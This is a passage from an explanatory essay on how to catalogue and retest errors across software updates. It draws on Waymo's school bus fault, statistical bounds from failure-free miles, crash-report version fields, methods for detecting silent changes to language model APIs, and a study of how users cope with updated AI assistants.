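A catalogue also has many entries, and usually each needs its own trials. At 3,000 trials each, 200 rare errors require 600,000 trials per release. If each trial is a one-minute simulation, 1,000 computers can finish in ten hours. If each is an agent task that costs a dollar, the bill is $600,000 per release.

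Even then, if all 200 errors still occur once in 1,000 trials, about ten won't appear in their 3,000 trials, and a careless maintainer would delete them. To have a 95% chance of seeing all 200, the tester needs about 8,300 trials for each.

Also, a clean result suggests only that the error now occurs less than about once in 1,000 trials, not that it is gone. A service that answers a million such requests a day could still fail hundreds of times daily. The entry should therefore record the number of trials as well as the result.

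### What a suite of old failures leaves out

A suite of only the old version's failures can't reveal negative flips. In the earlier example of 1,000 test cases, it would contain the 200 old errors and miss all 60 new ones.

The simplest improvement is to keep cases the old version got right in the suite too. Rerunning all 1,000 cases would reveal all 60 new errors. This is more work, and the suite still covers only situations that somebody thought to include.

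A developer can also tune the software to the suite, deliberately or not. Suppose a new release passes 95 of 100 scenarios that its engineers have worked on for months, but only 40 of 100 similar scenarios they have never seen. The second result is the better estimate of how the cars will behave in traffic. Someone has to keep the unseen scenarios away from the engineers and replace them once the engineers have used them to correct the software.

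Waymo's reviewers receive a "hillclimbing report", with measures that engineers check often and try to improve from one release to the next. Favarò and colleagues explain that the report supplements the formal criteria and that the measures aren't targets for automatic optimisation. Still, engineers who use a measure to choose between changes will tend to keep the ones that improve it, including some that help only on the test cases.

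### Where new entries come from

Automatically generated test cases can reveal new errors. Fuzzing programs repeatedly change a scenario, for example by moving a pedestrian or adding rain, until the simulated car does something wrong. Each failure can become a new catalogue entry and regression test. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) thought one such method could support regression testing of new versions.

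Engineers need variations of a known failure to find out whether a fix also covers similar situations. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write these variations, starting from 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system. For each failure, the method first described the cause, such as another vehicle blocking the car's route. The language model then proposed changes to the traffic, route or weather that should leave this cause in place, and ordinary software turned the proposals into simulations.

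Of 180 variants, 65 (36%) clearly reproduced the original cause, and another 34 partly reproduced it. When the language model received only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure, 53 variants clearly reproduced the cause and 27 partly did. The difference in clear reproductions could be due to chance (p = 0.104), but the difference in the combined total was statistically significant (p = 0.011).

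Automatic checks could not replace the human reviewers. In 94 of the 180 simulations, the car committed some violation, but often not for the original reason. In one case, the simpler method turned a collision with another vehicle into a red-light violation. If engineers filed the red-light violation under the original collision, the catalogue would mix up two unrelated errors. The method clearly reproduced 62.5% of failures with one type of violation but only 5.6% of those with three.

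Generated cases still come from a simulator, which may lack the detail that triggers an error on a real street. Developers therefore use staged rollouts, in which a small share of cars or users gets the new version first and engineers watch for problems before expanding it. This limits the harm from an unexpected error and makes the error easier to trace to the new version, because other cars or users are still on the old one.

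However, a small first stage will miss most rare errors. By the earlier calculation, an error that occurs with one school bus in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters to find, and vehicles would encounter almost no school buses during a summer holiday rollout. So monitoring has to continue after the last stage, and each confirmed failure should go into the suite before the next release.

### Would a school bus test have caught the 2025 fault?

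A school bus scenario would probably have caught Waymo's 2025 fault if it had been detailed enough. Waymo does not say in its recall report whether its test suite contained one. It very likely did in some form, because stopping for school buses is a basic traffic rule, and the company had published its criterion for such rules months before the August release.

Whether a regression test catches a fault depends largely on its pass condition. The cars often slowed or stopped correctly and then drove on too early, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass. To detect the fault, the test had to keep the simulated bus's arm out for long enough and require the car to stay stopped until the arm went back in.

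To reveal the fault, the test also had to run the new prediction software together with the planner. The fault arose when new predictions reached an older feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles. A planning test like those of Huai and colleagues uses recorded predictions. If engineers had recorded them on a drive with the old software, the planner would have received the old predictions and stayed behind the bus, and the test would have passed on the faulty release every time.

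Even a complete simulation might have missed the error if it included too few variations. Waymo reports that the cars drove on only "in certain circumstances". If this happened at one bus in 100, engineers would have needed about 300 different encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it. And one or two failures might not have stopped the release if the reviewers looked mainly at the score for a large group of traffic-rule scenarios.

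The staged rollout doesn't seem to have revealed the fault either. The release dates from August 20, but the first known event came on September 22, after the broad deployment in mid-September. If 5% of the fleet used the new software for the four weeks before broad deployment, those cars would have driven 400,000 miles, based on two million miles a week for the whole fleet. At the later rate of one citation per 1.5 million miles, the chance of at least one citation over that distance was only about 23%.

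Field monitoring found the fault, and Waymo validated the hotfix before installing it in stages. A good regression test could catch the same fault if a later release brought it back. But it would not have prevented the error in January 2026, when the car stopped for the bus, then passed it after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the signals were off. To cover that error, the test would have to include the assistant.

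## How much does the old version's safety record say about the new one?

An old version's long safety record is good evidence about a new version only if there are separate reasons to believe that the update did no harm. If an assessor is 90% sure that it did none, even unlimited accident-free driving by the old version guarantees only 90% confidence in the new one at release. Raising that confidence requires driving the new version, for a great many miles if the accidents in question are rare.

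### Miles without an accident

Suppose a car has the same small probability *r* of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, testers have to drive so far that a car with rate *r* would probably have had a fatal crash by then:

- e^(−*rn*) ≤ 1 − *C*
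- *n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95% confidence, the distance is roughly 3 / *r*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The same rule gave 3,000 trials for an error that occurs once in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so matching human drivers with 95% confidence takes:

- *n* = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

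Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the distance required is only 3.9 million miles. Both distances are minimums, and one death along the way raises the 275 million miles for deaths to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles for deaths and 161 million for injuries.

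The 95% means that a car exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It is not the probability that the car is as safe as a human driver.

Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars, which would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles, even running day and night at 25 mph. On a safety mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones objected, asking why there should be only 100 cars. He has a point, since Waymo reported in early 2026 that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover the distance in about 16 months. But Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to be allowed into mass use. It is easier to tell whether a fleet already in mass use has been safe. Each update raises the harder question again, because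 the new software soon runs on every car and has no record of its own.

### Starting again from zero

As Strigini points out, the rule also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. If the rule is applied strictly, the count must restart from zero after every update. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have to run the same software for well over a year to complete the 275 million miles, but the release that caused its school bus fault was in broad use for about nine weeks.

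The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past operation only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They consider this too strict. A small change can make a system far less reliable, but it rarely does, and 100 million safe miles are still useful evidence after an engineer corrects a map. The comparisons of language models also suggest that an old version's record remains relevant, since successive versions shared many more errors than unrelated models would.

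Taking the old version's estimated safety as the starting estimate for the new version, then updating it with the new version's test results, can make the new version look safer than it is. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this can happen even when the new version is certain to be better than the old one.

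In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that the old system has a fault that makes it fail once in 10 uses. Without the fault, it never fails. If the fault exists, the update makes these failures a hundred times rarer. Testers then run the new version 100 times and see no failures.

- If they still expect the fault to strike once in 10 uses, the chance of a clean result despite the fault is 0.9^100, or 0.003%. They conclude that the fault is almost certainly absent.
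- In fact it now strikes once in 1,000 uses, and the chance of a clean result despite the fault is 0.999^100, or 90%. The probability that the fault is still there has barely moved, from 50% to 47.5%.

The update made the system safer and also made its remaining fault harder to find.

### Working from the least favourable case

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and his colleagues have worked on for years, is a more careful way to reuse an old record. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the car drive, then adjusts these probabilities using its record. Hardly anyone can justify such a detailed starting point. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

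Take a single version first. The target is at most one death per 100 million miles. From the design work and earlier tests, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times better than that, with at most one death per 10 billion miles. In the least favourable case, the other 10% belongs to a car that only just misses the target, because such a car is the hardest to expose by driving. After *n* miles without a death:

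- confidence = 0.9 × e^(−*n* / 10 billion) / [0.9 × e^(−*n* / 10 billion) + 0.1 × e^(−*n* / 100 million)]

Confidence reaches 95% at 75.5 million miles, the figure Salako and colleagues use as their reference case. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Kalra and Paddock's slightly easier target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

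Most of that saving comes from the assessor's initial confidence. The driving only has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who began at 50% would need 297 million miles, almost the same as the 300 million from the simple rule, and one who began at 95% would need none. So a developer that wants credit for fewer miles has to justify the 90% with evidence other than miles driven.

### The chance that the new version is no worse

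To use the old version's record, the assessor must also estimate the chance that the new version is no worse than the old one, which Salako and colleagues write as φ (phi). They discuss several grounds for this belief. Engineers may have built the new version to the same specification with better methods, or removed known defects from the old one, though bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. The strongest case is adding an independent safety monitor to the old system. If the monitor works as intended, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed too, so there are no negative flips, but retraining a driving network doesn't guarantee this.

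How the assessor words the belief turns out to matter a great deal. Compare these two:

- There is a 95% chance that the new version is no worse than the old one.
- Whatever the old version's true accident rate, there is a 95% chance that the new version is no worse.

They sound alike, but the first allows the 5% of doubt to fall entirely on the case in which the old version was exceptionally safe. Each further mile the old version drives safely makes that case more likely, and so makes it more likely that the update did harm. In the examples of Salako and colleagues, guaranteed confidence in the new version peaks when the old one has driven roughly 500 million miles without a death, and then declines. If the old version's record is short, the new version needs more than the 75.5 million miles it would need if the assessor ignored that record.

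That result looks absurd, and it is really a warning about a badly specified belief. The wording that starts with "whatever" avoids it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this stronger belief "unconditional improvement", and they concentrate on cases in which the assessor trusts the improvement more than the original engineering. As the old version's accident-free miles grow without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new version approaches:

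- confidence = φ × e^(−*n* / 10 billion) / [φ × e^(−*n* / 10 billion) + (1 − φ) × e^(−*n* / 100 million)]

Here *n* is the number of miles driven by the new version alone, and the two rates are the same as in the earlier example. The formula is the same as for a single version, with φ in place of 0.9. With a perfect predecessor, the question is therefore how likely it is that the update did no harm, rather than how good the engineering was.

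| Chance that the new version is no worse (φ) | Guaranteed confidence at release | New miles without a death for 95% | New miles without a death for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 157 million | 324 million |
| 90% | 90% | 75.5 million | 242 million |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 167 million |
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |

This is a generous concession to the old record compared with starting from zero. It also puts all the weight on φ, where a small doubt can cost a lot. Littlewood and colleagues give a bound for the simplest case, in which the assessor knows the old system's failure probability exactly:

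- worst-case average failure probability of the new system = 1 − φ × (1 − old failure probability)

If the old system fails once in a million uses and φ is 99%, the bound is about 1%, or ten thousand times the old failure rate. It is this high because it allows for a worse version that fails every time. A morning of testing would rule out such a version, but ruling out less extreme faults takes the long distances in the table.

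### Where φ could come from

Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar changes to similar systems have reduced reliability. The sample size for such an estimate is the number of updates, and the number of miles hardly matters. By the rule for failure-free operation, a developer would need 59 harmless updates in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 updates does harm. The developer would also have to know that each of the 59 was harmless, which brings back the original problem when accidents are rare.

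New versions are sometimes worse than old ones. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on toxic comments, the newer version did at least as well as the older one in only 41% of the comparisons. But OpenAI was not trying to improve that skill, and φ should be higher for an update that engineers designed and checked as a safety improvement.

Even a well-founded φ applies only to the total rate of an event, such as deaths, so a release that is "no worse" can still contain new errors.

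Bishop and colleagues suggest making a smaller claim and renewing it often. A developer works out how far the fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, instead of proving that deaths will always be rare. Each stretch of safe driving extends this "confidence horizon", and the developer can start with a few cars. The horizon is a distance, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If the evidence supports another 10 million miles, for example, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a week uses them up in ten weeks, and one that drives 4 million does so in two and a half.

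All these methods depend on what the records contain. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that count a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that claims based on such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. Published fleet statistics usually omit which software release was driving.

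### What Waymo's crash statistics combine

Waymo publishes the largest set of such statistics. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
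| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had. They had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58. The human figure for injuries includes an adjustment for crashes that nobody reports to the police, and Waymo also adjusts for which parts of each city its cars drive in. Errors in these adjustments might change the 82% somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

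Waymo does not break its results down by release or give a release schedule with them. It explains that splitting the miles would make the statistics less conclusive, and that researchers who study features such as automatic emergency braking often combine data from several manufacturers. For the safety of a particular version, it refers readers to its pre-release reviews. The combined figure is weighted towards recent software because the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) put the total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the following three months contributed about 50 million, nearly a fifth of the total through June.

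Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that was the minimum for a single unchanged car design with no deaths.

An average over several releases can hide a bad one, just as an average over cities can hide a poor result in one city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses count different crashes in different years, so both may be right, but the Austin result was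 not visible in the 68% average.

Some errors never enter the statistics. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the incidents in 2026 when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. It also counts only crashes, so a mile in which a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is treated the same as a mile driven without error.

### Thirty million miles per release

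Suppose, since the real figure isn't public, that each Waymo release drives 30 million miles before the next one replaces it. At 4 million miles a week, this takes seven or eight weeks, and the 271 million miles would cover about nine releases. If a certain kind of accident never happens during one release, the rule gives:

- highest rate still possible at 95% confidence = 3 / 30 million = one in 10 million miles

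If the tenth release has a new fault that causes one serious-injury crash per 20 million miles on average, there is a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) that the fault causes none during the release's 30 million miles. The next table shows the average effect, assuming the release otherwise matches its predecessors.

| | Serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
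| Nine earlier releases together | 1.1 | 95% fewer |
| Tenth release alone | 6.1 | 71% fewer |
| All ten together | 1.6 | 92% fewer |

The tenth release is more than five times as dangerous as its predecessors, yet the published figure would fall only from 95% to 92%. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis might reasonably accept this, because even the faulty release is much safer than human drivers. But for someone who maintains an error catalogue, the tenth release adds a serious new entry, and the combined figure gives almost no reason to look for it.

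Common accidents are easier to track. Over 30 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 20 injury crashes and human drivers about 113, a large enough difference to show clearly how a release that drove that far compares with human drivers. Comparing one release with the next is harder. If the count rose from 20 to 30, the increase would be only 1.4 times its standard error (√(20 + 30) ≈ 7), and chance could easily explain it. Both comparisons would be weaker if each release drove fewer miles.

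The combined record supports a claim about the average of past releases, weighted by how far each one drove. Extending that claim to the next release assumes that it will be like the others, and the evidence for that assumption is nine releases, not 271 million miles. Even if none of the nine had introduced a serious new fault, the rule for failure-free operation would allow a 28% chance that the tenth does.

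## Do public records show which version made an error?

Public records rarely show which version made an error. American crash report forms have included a field for the version since 2021, but companies can keep their answer confidential, and a product name now seems to be enough. Anyone can test whether a language model service has changed, but such tests don't show which mistakes changed. Developers and regulators hold most of the detailed version records.

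### The version field in American crash reports

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency has changed the report's version field twice.

| Form in use | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| From 2021 | One entry for the hardware and software version numbers |
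| From May 15, 2023 | Separate entries for the system, hardware and software versions |
| From June 16, 2025 | One entry called "automation feature version" |

The 2023 form suited an error catalogue best because it had a field for the software version in use at the time of the crash and a separate box for "unknown", as defined in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) describes the current entry as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator", but a trade name like Full Self-Driving covers years of releases.

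The new form probably no longer has a separate software field. NHTSA lists only three entries on the form that a company may claim as confidential: the feature version, the narrative, and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. If the software field still existed, companies would now have to publish information in it that they could previously withhold. A Federal Register notice from May 2026 describes the deleted fields as ones "that are not safety critical".

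That is a strange description of a software version, if the version was among them. In the same month, Roach (2026) explained for NHTSA in *Supporting Statements Part A* that the agency needs monthly rather than quarterly reports partly because of over-the-air updates. The agency did have a reason to simplify the form, since it expects the companies' yearly paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208, although the shorter form is only one of several causes.

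The order also requires a company to file an updated report when it learns something new about certain fields, but the version isn't one of them. A company that first enters "unknown" can therefore leave that entry unchanged, though NHTSA asks companies to correct outright errors.

### What companies withhold

According to the trade magazine FleetOwner, companies could already withhold the version under the original order, before the 2025 amendment. A redaction shows only that the company has claimed confidentiality. NHTSA keeps the entry secret until its chief counsel rules on the claim, and the public data don't show whether the chief counsel has ruled.

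Most public crash reports for driver-assistance systems don't give the software version. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla has filed roughly 85% of the reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and withholds the version on virtually all of them. Tesla's large share doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous. They probably drive the most miles with such systems, and NHTSA notes that companies whose cars transmit more data learn of more crashes.

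In one of the crashes that Electrek matched to local news, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and an 82-year-old man in another car died. According to Tesla's report, driver assistance was engaged and the car's speed was 4 mph, which Electrek interprets as a sign of a rolling stop. Tesla had disabled rolling stops in early 2022, but without the release number, readers can't check whether the car's software was from before or after that change. The crash could be a case of the old behaviour, its return in a later release or a different failure, and each would need a different catalogue entry.

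The date of a crash is a poor guide to the software version because the public files give only the month and year. In mid-September 2025, Waymo broadly deployed the release with the school bus fault, so a report dated "September 2025" could concern either the old software or the new. The production dates in recall filings narrow down the version further, but only for errors that led to a recall.

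Companies can lift their own redactions. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla withheld the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports for most of a year, then refiled the reports with the narratives visible. In two of the 17 crashes, a remote operator had taken over and driven the car into a fence or a barricade. Anyone cataloguing the crashes by version number alone would have attributed both to the software release.

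### Crashes without miles

Even if companies published every version number, the public couldn't calculate error rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far these drive. Ten crashes on one release and five on the next could mean that the new release is safer, or that cars drove half as far on it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location. It also asked for one clean record per crash, because the files contain many duplicates with conflicting details. In its own study, IIHS discarded 25% of the unique records because they involved private land, manual driving or no crash. It then set aside 78% of the rest as milder than the crashes people report to the police, which left about one record in six. IIHS did not ask for software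 versions. Fleet totals were enough for its study, which compared robotaxis with human drivers, but a catalogue of errors by version would need mileage broken down by release as well as by city.

Some crashes never reach the public records, or reach them late. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. By then, a car that still runs may have received another update, so the company needs a log of which software version was installed on the day of the crash.

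### The UN's software identification number

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers later changes to its software. The manufacturer assigns an identification number, the RXSWIN, to the software relevant to each approval. The X stands for the regulation, so an automated lane-keeping system approved under Regulation 157 has an R157SWIN. An inspector can read the number from the car electronically. If the car doesn't store one, the manufacturer has to declare which software versions belong to which approval.

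The number has to change only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so two releases that brake differently for cyclists can carry the same number if the existing approval covers both. Regulation 156 also requires the manufacturer to keep records of each update and the software versions involved, but these are for the authority, and the public can't consult them.

Regulation 157 comes closer to providing the records required for a catalogue. It requires a car with an approved lane-keeping system to log events such as the system switching on or prompting the driver to take over, and the software present at each event must be identifiable. An investigator with access to the log can then match a failure to the software present at the time without relying on the manufacturer to recall it.

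The UN's newer rules extend approval to automated driving systems in general. They rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer must keep the safety case up to date as the software changes, monitor the cars in service, and return to the authority when an update affects what it approved. None of this applies in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

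### Snapshots and moving names

Language model developers give dated names, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to snapshots whose weights should stay the same for as long as the service offers them. A product name such as "ChatGPT", or a moving label like "chat-latest", refers to whichever model the developer currently serves under that name. Nobody can retest an error catalogued only as "ChatGPT invented a court case", because the entry doesn't identify the model.

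A snapshot is much better, but it keeps only the weights constant, so an error could still come from a fault on the serving computers, like those that affected Claude in 2025. Developers also retire old snapshots, after which outsiders can't rerun a case on them.

Another doubt arises because the company that runs a model may not be the one that made it. Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, and the host may compress the weights to save money or change the settings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 such services for Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had released. They collected about ten answers from each source to each of some 25 prompts, and checked whether answers from the same source resembled each other more than answers from different sources did. Eleven services differed from Meta's weights, while chance would account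 for only one or two at a 5% false-alarm rate. Some differed from Meta's model more than a different model would have.

The problem is worse with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers statistically different from those of the official models on hard maths and science questions. A customer of that reseller who reports an error "in GPT-5" may be describing another model.

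### Detecting a change with the letter "x"

Comparing whole answers is too expensive to do every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a far cheaper signal. Some services report the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its leading candidates for the next token. Almost any change to the weights shifts these numbers a little, whatever the prompt. The method works as follows:

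1. Send the letter "x" and request a single token of output, along with the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
2. Repeat this every hour, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.
3. For each candidate token, calculate its average log probability over 24 consecutive replies, and again over the next 24.
4. Calculate the change score, which is the average size of the difference between the two sets of averages.
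5. Report a change if the score is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Suppose three candidates had average log probabilities of −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 on Monday, and −2.0, −0.3 and −4.1 on Tuesday. The differences are 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1, so the score is their average, 1.3. A score of 1.0 means a typical candidate's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so small changes fall below these thresholds.

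To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open models in 290 ways, such as by training them a little more or deleting some of their weights. For this test, they used ten replies from each version and no fixed threshold.

| Method | How often a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 91.5% | $0.14 |
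| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparing answers, as Gao and colleagues do | 67.0% | $146 |

A coin toss would score 50% in the middle column. The method could detect even a single step of extra training.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Of the four providers they contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable.

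The researchers found no changes in 19 of OpenAI's own services, which they followed for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes per service per year, they would have expected about six, so the result is some evidence that OpenAI's services are more stable than average. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o stayed the same from June to December 2025, as a dated snapshot should. Over the same months, a GPT-4o service on Microsoft's Azure cloud changed once.

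Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for "border inputs", short prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but a border input sometimes produces one of the tied words and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing.

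Researchers sent each service five border inputs, which are prompts with two equally likely replies, three times a day. If the two replies to a prompt are still equally likely, all three responses will agree a quarter of the time by chance, so testing a single prompt would raise many false alarms. All three responses would agree for every one of the five prompts on only about one day in 1,000. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 services changed and stayed changed for at least four days.

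One of these eight had a public explanation. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Together AI announced the redirect in its changelog, but a program that kept using the old name would have received the new model's answers without any error message. So even a name that includes a version number identifies a model reliably only while the host keeps serving that model under that name.

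Neither method shows what a change did. New weights and new hardware can look the same, and in one case the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial repair. The sensible response to an alarm is to rerun the regression tests.

### What the law makes developers report

Public incident databases collect failures of AI systems mainly from news stories. The AI Incident Database records the date, the alleged developer and deployer, and who was harmed, but it has no standard field for the version. Journalists usually write only "ChatGPT" or "a Tesla", so the version is usually missing from the source material too.

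New laws require developers to report more, but mainly about extreme risks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They must update the report when a change undermines their reasons for considering the model safe enough. Each update must include a changelog and a version number. After a serious incident, they must also name the model involved. The public gets summaries of these documents at most.

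California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but it doesn't define that phrase. The report must include the release date and intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks. Many developers already publish system cards with more information than the law requires. Developers must also tell the state when a critical safety incident occurred and what happened, but the law doesn't require them to identify the model's version. It also exempts these incident reports from public records requests.

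An update that makes a model drop decimal points from medical doses would probably trigger none of these duties. The code and SB 53 both address dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, so a developer can comply fully without identifying which version made an everyday error.

### Updates described in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, can approve some updates before they are made. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a significant change to a device. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without applying again.

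The plan has three parts. The first describes the permitted changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses their benefits and risks, and how the changes might affect each other.

A hypothetical plan for the earlier example, software that detects diabetic eye disease, might let the manufacturer retrain it for one additional type of camera. The new version must find at least 90% of diseased eyes in 2,000 images from that camera and do no worse than the previous version on images from the old cameras. If it fails either test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Retraining it to detect glaucoma would need a separate application.

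These plans are useful for a catalogue because each authorised update has a stated purpose and a test that the manufacturer had to choose before seeing the results. But the tests usually set minimum averages, which don't prevent negative flips. The plans also suit narrow devices better than a general chatbot, whose developer could hardly list every behaviour that the next round of training might change.

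### What a usable entry would need

A catalogue entry is useful to outsiders only if it lets them try to reproduce the error and see whether it still happens. The next table shows what the clinic from the earlier examples might record about its transcription software. The details are invented.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Release | Speech model snapshot of March 2, 2026, in version 4.1 of the clinic's app |
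| Settings | English, standard instructions, noise filter on |
| Conditions | Spoken doses below 1 milligram; the decimal point was missing in 6 of 40 recordings |
| Retest | Snapshot of June 9, same app, settings and recordings; 0 errors in 40 |

The settings matter because the noise filter might be removing the word "point". The number of recordings matters because 40 clean results are weak evidence. A snapshot that fails on about 7% of such doses would still have a 5% chance of passing all 40. The entry should therefore stay in the catalogue, marked as "not seen since June 9", and the pharmacist should keep checking small doses until someone runs a larger test.

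## What happens to people who have learned the old version's mistakes?

People who have learned the old version's mistakes can do worse after an update, even if the system itself has improved. They learned where the old version was reliable and saved their checking for the rest, so they keep trusting the system in places where it now fails.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to people who have learned the old version's mistakes. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises the accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may keep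 trusting its predictions for them without checking and make wrong decisions.

### A game with a faulty assistant

Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they labeled 150 box-like objects as defective or not defective. An AI assistant called Marvin suggested an answer for each object. Accepting the suggestion earned the worker 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

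The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only which cases Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every suggestion earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and workers had to know Marvin's error profile to make money.

After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the same kind of object still caused the errors. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects it used to get right.

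The compatible update improved the joint performance of workers and their assistant, Marvin. With the incompatible update, they performed worse together than workers who kept the older, less accurate Marvin.

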